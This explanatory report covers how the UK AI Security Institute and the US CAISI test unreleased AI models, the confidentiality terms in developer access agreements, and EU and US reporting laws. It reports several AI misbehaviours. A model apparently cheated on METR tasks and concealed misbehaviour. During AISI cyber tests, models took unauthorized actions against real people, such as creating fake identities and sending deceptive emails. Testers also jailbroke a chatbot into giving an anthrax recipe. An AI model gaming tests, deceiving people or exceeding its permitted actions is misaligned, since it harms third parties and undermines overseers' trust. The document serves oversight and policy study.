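# Can a government AI institute publicly confirm what an unreleased model can do? Information sharing, disclosure limits and verification

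## Testing models the public cannot use

An unreleased AI model is one that its developer has not made generally available. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some of these models. They look mainly for abilities that affect national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies give them access voluntarily, under agreements that limit what the institutes may make public. A company can therefore announce that it has built a dangerous model, and a government institute can know whether that is true, while everyone else has to rely on the company's claim.

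How outsiders can check a claim about an unreleased model depends partly on why the developer is holding it back. Some models are awaiting release, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was when AISI tested it in 2026, according to a government spokesperson in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story on the website of the investment platform AJ Bell. Anyone who doubts a claim about such a model can wait for the launch and check it then. Other models go only to chosen partners, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. Those few outsiders can run the model on the developer's terms.

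Developers also keep some models for their own staff, and outsiders may not even know these models exist. Staff use them for research, writing code or building the next model. AISI's directors raised this last use in November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The prime minister read their words out at a parliamentary hearing, and the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes their statement that companies "are now using AI to build their next models".

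A model can move from one of these groups to another within days, and it can change in the meantime. Developers save successive versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may give testers one checkpoint but release another.

### What a capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Its result, a capability finding, includes the test conditions as well as the score. For example, "The model broke into a simulated company network" is incomplete without details of which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, whether anyone was defending the network, and whether the model's safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests) were on.

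*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) account of its first year, describes its testing methods. The method that needs the fewest resources is a large set of questions in one domain, with a second AI model grading the answers against a rubric written by human experts. Testers can run thousands of these questions quickly, but AISI warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone.

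Agent evaluations are more demanding. Testers give the model a task with many steps, along with software, known as scaffolding, that provides tools and helps it recover from errors. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. This is easy to score because the model either finds the text or doesn't. One of AISI's larger exercises is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

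Other tests rely on people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get something dangerous out of the model. They probe in depth but cover few scenarios, and they usually try each one only once. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and how well they do it with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow, but they come closest to measuring what a government wants to know about, say, bioweapons, since much dangerous information is already online.

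A developer's launch date may not leave enough time before release for all three tiers of testing in a plan AISI described. The first tier is automated tests, which take a few days to run and one or two weeks to check and report. If those results look worrying, the second tier adds a week or two of manual work. The third is several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study.

Testing what a model can do differs from testing whether its safeguards hold, though news reports often confuse the two. In May 2026 The New York Times watched AISI staff ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The initial refusal showed that a plain request would not work, but not whether the model could produce a recipe. This is why developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Even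 then, testers may miss some capabilities. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out the most that a determined attacker might get from a model.

### Why governments want results early

Many more people can misuse a model once it is released, so a government that starts testing on launch day is already late. Testing earlier also gives the developer time to fix flaws. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that his group had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The group passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

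Officials also want early warning of what new models can do. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the Trump administration had put speed first but still wanted to understand the security implications of new models before they reached the market. If a government knows early which models can hack, it can tell hospitals and banks to patch their systems. Officials also learn how far along the competition with other countries is.

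None of this requires telling the public. A developer can fix a safeguard after a private report, and a minister can act on a confidential briefing. Only one of the usual reasons for independent testing depends on publication. It is to provide "an independent source of verification of claims made by companies", which AISI put first on its own list. An institute can do most of its job well without verifying those claims publicly. AISI publishes research, but it shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies.

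### AISI and CAISI

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park that November. The government renamed it on 14 February 2025. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

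AISI's place in government has changed. In 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it answered to ministers like any other part of a ministry. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and shared out its functions, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy and "engagement with" AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing AISI's senior appointments, as in its *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November, AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent.

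AISI's funding is substantial by the standards of the field. DSIT set aside £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

CAISI is much smaller. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*,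 include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is roughly an eighth of AISI's yearly budget. In June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it.

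Its leadership has also been unsteady. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director for four days in April 2026. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. In October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried their account and also reported that the center had stopped publishing its evaluation reports.

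CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. AISI has no regulatory power, its findings are not binding, and the UK has no single AI law like the one the European Union passed in 2024, as the business magazine Raconteur points out. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Asked about this in Parliament, the prime minister spoke about AI's risks and benefits in general. A government spokesperson told the Press Association that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic, which does not contradict the report. CAISI also depends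 on voluntary agreements. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, does have legal powers to demand information and access.

### A claim that outsiders cannot check

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser", as the law firm Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses* recounts. Anthropic was keeping the model from the public for that reason, so a bank's head of security who read the announcement could not run Mythos to check the claim. Anthropic would presumably publish a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, but that is the company's account of its own product.

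A company may play down a model's dangers to avoid regulation, or exaggerate them because a model too powerful to sell makes for good advertising. Suspicion of exaggeration is common enough that Darren Jones, a former British minister, described the AI debate in September as ranging from warnings of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" ahead of a stock-market listing. Anthropic was then preparing a listing that might value it at $2 trillion.

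AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it published findings six days after the announcement. Ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) soon wrote to business leaders about the threat in *AI cyber threats* and, as Wiggin reports, cited AISI's judgment that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Without AISI's findings, the bank would have had only the announcement to go on. The findings gave it a second opinion from people who had run the model and had no financial stake in its developer.

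AISI issued a public confirmation, which is a statement by an evaluator, in its own name, that it tested a given model and obtained a given result. NIST's announcement that CAISI had tested unreleased models does not qualify, because NIST named no model and gave no result. A system card that quotes an institute's findings does not qualify either, because it is the developer's statement. The same is true of a minister who cites the findings, because the minister speaks for the government.

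### Three questions inside one

"Can an institute confirm this?" runs together three questions, which have different answers and call for different evidence.

Contract and law determine whether the institute may publicly confirm what an unreleased model can do. An access agreement is the contract or memorandum under which a developer lets an evaluator test a model, and it may include terms on confidentiality and publication. Statutes on trade secrets or classified information may apply regardless of what the agreement allows. In the United States, a model that the National Security Agency designates as having advanced cyber capabilities is a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

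An institute that is free to publish may still decide not to, or its minister may make that decision for it. It may fear that publishing would help attackers or lead the developer to refuse access next time. Officials sometimes give a neither-confirm-nor-deny response, which is a refusal to say whether information exists. This works only if they give the same response whether or not the information exists. If an institute denied testing models it had not tested but declined to comment on those it had, "no comment" would reveal that it had tested the model.

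How much an institute's statement establishes depends on the testing behind it. The institute might have tested an earlier checkpoint than the one the company is talking about, or had a week when it needed two months. A model that takes over a simulated network might fail against a real one that people are defending. AISI has written that the science is too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe, so even a full and frank report from an institute leaves some uncertainty.

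If a reporter asks CAISI about an unreleased model and gets no answer, that reflects the center's contracts or policy, and the reporter can't infer anything about the model from it.

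## What developers and evaluators agree to share

Most of the agreements that govern what an institute may say about a model are not public. The most detailed wording available comes from OpenAI, which in 2025 published excerpts from its contracts with private testers.

| Agreement | Is the text public? | What is known about publishing results |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic (2024, since renegotiated) | No | The 2024 versions had no provision for public transparency |
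| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | No | Nothing |
| White House framework for covered frontier models (August 2026) | No | It should contain nondisclosure terms, wording unknown |
| UK memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2025) | Yes | No terms on who may publish test results |
| AISI's testing agreements with developers | No | AISI aims to publish a selection of its results |
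| OpenAI's contracts with private testers | Excerpts only | OpenAI must approve publication in writing |

### From the offer to the feedback

Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum under which the US center would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024), so either company could presumably have stopped providing access at any time.

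By May 2026 the center had renegotiated both earlier agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST said the changes reflected directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which clauses had changed.

The developer also chooses what to hand over. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what the company gives private testers. By default, they get models that are ready for public release or close to it. If a test requires it, OpenAI may supply a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. For GPT-5, testers in cybersecurity and biosafety had versions with and without the usual safeguards. Some other groups could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which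 it works through a problem before answering. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) "non-public tooling and safeguard details", according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

Developers share much less with most outside evaluators than with CAISI and AISI. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes external evaluators as typically short of access, technical information and time. Many can only send a model prompts and read its replies, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the work of CAISI and AISI as an example of deeper access. It also lists some ordinary ways a test can go wrong. A developer may update the model halfway through, which invalidates the earlier results, or switch testers to a weaker version without telling them when its servers are busy.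 If an agreement doesn't specify the version, an evaluator can be left unsure which one it tested.

Quite a few officials may then see the results. In the United States, evaluators from across government can take part in the testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from different agencies that CAISI convenes. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments. In Britain, AISI's findings go to companies, "national security partners and international counterparts", according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

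The developer gets feedback on what to fix. In 2024 the US center planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST later reported that both companies had made concrete security improvements as a result. The public learned the details from blog posts by the two companies, and both institutes directed their readers to those posts. This is an easy way for an institute to make some of its work public without publishing anything a developer might object to, but it lets the developer choose which findings to describe and how.

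### Publication terms in the institutes' agreements

The 2024 American agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They might still have let the center publish with the company's consent, or even without it, but outsiders can't tell without the text. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements does not list reporting to the public among their purposes, which are sharing information, encouraging companies to improve their products, and helping the government understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition.

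The British memoranda are public, but they mostly cover subjects other than information sharing. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers infrastructure, public services and economic growth. Under its short section on security, the two sides "may" expand OpenAI's partnership with AISI to include a new program for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months, goes further. It provides for AISI to have "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, and for an exchange of information on capabilities, security risks and signs that AI progress is speeding up. A 2025 memorandum with Anthropic was about using the company's Claude assistant to improve public services, according to ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*.

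Neither the OpenAI nor the Google DeepMind text says who may publish a test result. Both are voluntary and not legally binding, and neither affects any binding agreements between the parties. Such agreements may well exist, since AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models in April 2026, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. The rules on confidentiality and publication would probably be in those agreements, which the government has not released.

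AISI and Google DeepMind have a separate research memorandum that provides for publishing. The AI Security Institute announced that it would cover "joint publications" and shared access to data and ideas, and Google DeepMind (2025) added that it would share proprietary models. The initial topics include how to monitor a model's chain of thought and how AI affects the economy. This research is useful, but both organisations must agree to a joint paper, so it can't replace an evaluator's independent statement about what a model can do.

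AISI's general policy suggests what its agreements allow. While it was still the AI Safety Institute, it wrote that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its evaluation results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Looking back on its first year, it explained that it could not release everything because the results "often contain sensitive material". Information can be proprietary without being dangerous, and the company that owns it will have a view on what counts as proprietary. If a developer regards the mere existence of its next model as a trade secret, this policy gives AISI a reason to withhold a finding that would not help an attacker.

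### Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3(b) required several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, to design a voluntary framework with AI developers within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

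The deadline counts back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often shorten it to "30 days before release". The public launch may come much later or not at all. The government could finish testing a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners, before any partner had it. At that point, nobody outside the company and the government could check a claim about the model. If a company keeps a model entirely to itself, there is no partner release to count back from.

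The order attaches conditions to this access that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, the government's use of what it receives, and nondisclosure, so they would mainly restrain officials. The order leaves their wording for later. The law firm Ropes & Gray told clients that the details "remain to be negotiated" and advised developers to study the terms closely before opting in. The order contains no provision for publishing a result.

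Section 3(a), which sets up the tests, is more restrictive. It calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, and the agencies may share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license, so a company that dislikes the terms can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers do so.

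The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose secrets the rules protect, had commented on a draft, but the people who might want to know the results had no part in shaping the rules. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who told Axios that only participating companies would get the details.

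Parts of the Trump administration's unpublished AI framework have leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of a model while the government examined it. If so, the framework would affect companies' internal use of models, which most earlier proposals did not regulate.

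Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This helps anyone who later relies on a government finding, because the tested version is more likely to match the released one. But it also means the government learns what a model can do later, possibly after the company's own staff have been using earlier versions for months.

On August 7, Protect Democracy used the freedom-of-information law to ask the Commerce Department and the White House science office for the framework's full text, participants and legal basis (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). A month later, Axios's *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that sources still didn't know how to engage the government, who would review the models or which models were covered.

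### What private evaluators sign

Private evaluators face the same problem as the institutes, and some of their terms are public. OpenAI requires its testers to sign nondisclosure agreements, and it reviews what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. Reviewing for accuracy gives a company more room to object than reviewing for confidentiality, because the company can dispute how a tester interpreted a result.

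The published excerpts allow a tester to use its work in research and academic publications if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes "Non-Public Models and outputs thereof", along with anything the tester created or discovered by using them. A model, or an individual version or snapshot of one, counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the tester wants to publish.

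Suppose a tester finds in March that a model can take over a simulated company network, and OpenAI launches the model in May. In April the whole finding is confidential. By June the tester has a much better case for publishing, but only if it tested the version that OpenAI released. One excerpt, apparently from a different contract, exempts results from confidentiality if they come from the publicly available version, and expressly excludes results from any other version. This exclusion could matter a great deal for dangerous capabilities, because the best evidence about them often comes from models with the safeguards removed, which OpenAI does not plan to sell. Under this wording, such evidence could stay confidential after the launch unless OpenAI approved its release.

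That excerpt also ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except those covering trade secrets. It allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, though the tester must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so a tester may be unable to explain why it isn't commenting.

OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative" and lists its work with CAISI and AISI separately from these contracts. A government institute may have negotiated different or better terms. The excerpts do show what one large developer asks for when it can write the contract.

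METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, has been the most open about working under such terms. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions. METR changed no conclusions, and it could publish anything that depended only on public information. But it noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

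The evaluation shows why non-public information matters. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If some of those scores were not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the conclusions that relied on them.

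METR is even more careful with unreleased models. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with or what the model can do, and they use code names. If a reporter asked METR about such a model, the person answering probably wouldn't know.

Even so, METR has published some information about companies' internal models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This is probably the closest a private evaluator has come to confirming what unreleased models can do, and it required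 the consent of four competing companies.

### Developers' promises to inform governments

Developers have also promised to tell governments about dangerous capabilities. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined the following year. One commitment was to share information with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous or emerging capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards.

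Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with government, both for their memoranda with the US center. All 16 belonged to the center's consortium, a forum for companies and researchers, but membership earned no credit because the researchers counted only non-public information and found no evidence that companies shared any there.

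Two out of 16 is a poor result, but it may understate how much companies shared with governments. The researchers counted only public evidence, and the companies had never promised to publish their dealings with government. A company that secretly briefed officials every month would have scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. The low score therefore doesn't prove that companies withheld information from governments, but it does show that outsiders had almost no way to check whether companies were keeping the promise. The researchers blame this on the commitments, which included no way to monitor compliance.

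The companies' own safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks, are not much firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

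Those scores cover risk management as a whole, so they provide little direct evidence about whether companies will tell governments what their models can do. The wording of the commitments is more informative. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps, including whether to pause development, which makes the commitments hard to break. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. The scores are based on what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse.

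In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," at the White House. It centers instead on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Morally binding" fairly describes all these promises. Some laws now compel developers to report certain things, but the institutes' access still depends on the developers' goodwill.

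### Does the fear of losing access change what evaluators publish?

If an evaluator with no legal powers publishes something a developer wanted to keep private, the developer can exclude it from testing the next model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites earlier research finding that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may also have reason to soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff.

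Access matters more than money in these arrangements, because an evaluator can get access to an unreleased model only from its developer. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers and never makes payment depend on the result. METR declines payment, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but accepts access and free use of the models.

A developer that shuts out an institute also loses free work by specialists who can find weaknesses in its safeguards, and people may notice, as they did when Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI.

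The most specific evidence on whether the fear of losing access has affected what gets published comes from METR's report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed the material the organization had removed, which included details and wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI six days before publication. He wrote that these cuts did not affect the conclusions or the tone. METR has an interest in saying so, but a list of cuts is much better than a general assurance, because someone who knows the material could contradict the list.

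Evaluators have also published unflattering findings about developers' models. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard setup, and that the model had concealed misbehavior. OpenAI approved the report. In August 2026, according to Nolan, AISI disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sending deceptive emails. The disclosure was also awkward for AISI, which had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.

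The report that Anthropic had withheld a model came the following month, but no public evidence links Anthropic's decision to anything AISI published. A US government request could also explain it. The government had asked developers not to give AISI new models before release, a request it later reversed, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). OpenAI continued to cooperate with AISI after the disclosure, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

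All of this evidence is limited to reports that were published. METR's website lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026 and marks 12 as partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. METR didn't need permission to test those models, and CAISI didn't need it for its published evaluation of DeepSeek. An evaluator does need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and if a developer blocked a report or an institute decided not to write one, METR's list wouldn't show it. METR's private reports to the four companies may differ from the public version, but only METR and the companies can compare them.

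## What reporting laws require and what stays confidential

The European Union and California already require developers to report some information about their most powerful models, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. Unlike voluntary agreements, these laws don't let developers opt out. Most of what developers must report about unreleased models goes to officials, who have to keep it confidential.

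| Report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Training passes 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Two weeks | A list of such models, minus trade secrets |
| EU model report (Code of Practice) | Putting a model on the market | AI Office | Before launch | A summary, in some cases |
| EU incident report | A serious incident | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Nothing automatically |
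| California transparency report | Giving outsiders a model to use | The public | By launch | The report, with redactions |
| California internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Nothing |
| California incident report | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymized yearly figures from 2027 |
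| New York's versions of the three California reports | Much the same | The public, or a state financial regulator | 72 hours for incidents, otherwise similar | Transparency reports, and anonymized yearly figures from 2028 |

Suppose a large American developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its staff use the model to write code and run experiments, and the company has no plans to sell it. Its testers find that the model can take over a well-defended corporate network without human help. The model hasn't harmed anyone, and the company hasn't given it to AISI or CAISI. Whether any authority learns of the finding depends largely on where the staff work and how the company writes up its risks.

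### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can do many kinds of tasks and are powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, but it doesn't have to include test results.

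Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The March finding wouldn't count as a serious incident because it came from a test.

Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and signatories must give the AI Office their safety frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Signatories also send the Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this report must describe how the developer has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Developers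 publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

The AI Office can demand a developer's documentation without waiting for a report. It can also evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an API or for the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

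All of this is useful only if the Act covers a model that never leaves the company, which is uncertain. The duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interprets this exclusion as ending at the first deployment, internal or external, so a company would lose it when its staff start using the model for real work. But Apollo Research acknowledges some uncertainty about general-purpose models.

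The European Commission's guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), supports a broad reading. It treats a model as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk. According to one of the Act's recitals, the harm such models could do is serious enough that they "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties, so a developer could still dispute this.

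A developer has two other arguments. The European Union exempted models that companies develop and use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a company might say that its model only does AI research. This would be hard to maintain if the model also wrote code for the company's products. The second argument depends on where the model is used. The European Union (2024) counted a company's own use of a system as putting it into service, but only if that use is in the Union. The company can plausibly say that the Act doesn't apply if everyone who uses the hypothetical model works in San Francisco, but that argument is much weaker if engineers in Dublin or Paris use it every day. In that case, the AI Office could demand the results of the March test if it had some reason to ask.

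The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act did little to settle this. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the duties for systemic-risk models, the AI Office's powers over those models or the confidentiality article. It also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that companies build on their own models, including the power to inspect business premises. An in-house coding tool could be such a system. But the Act's rules for systems mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a system's ability to hack wouldn't by itself break them.

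### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that covers risks from using their models internally.

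A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public reporting with the EU Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could harm security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, justify the redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

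Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A release to selected partners, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, probably counts as deployment, so the public should get a report even if most people can't use the model. Giving a model to CAISI for testing doesn't count. The hypothetical model has no outside users, so its developer doesn't have to publish a report on it.

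Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers can submit these summaries confidentially through an online portal.

The March finding could therefore reach the office by June, but the summary might not mention it. SB 53 calls for a summary of risk assessments rather than a list of what each model can do. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behavior:

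- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

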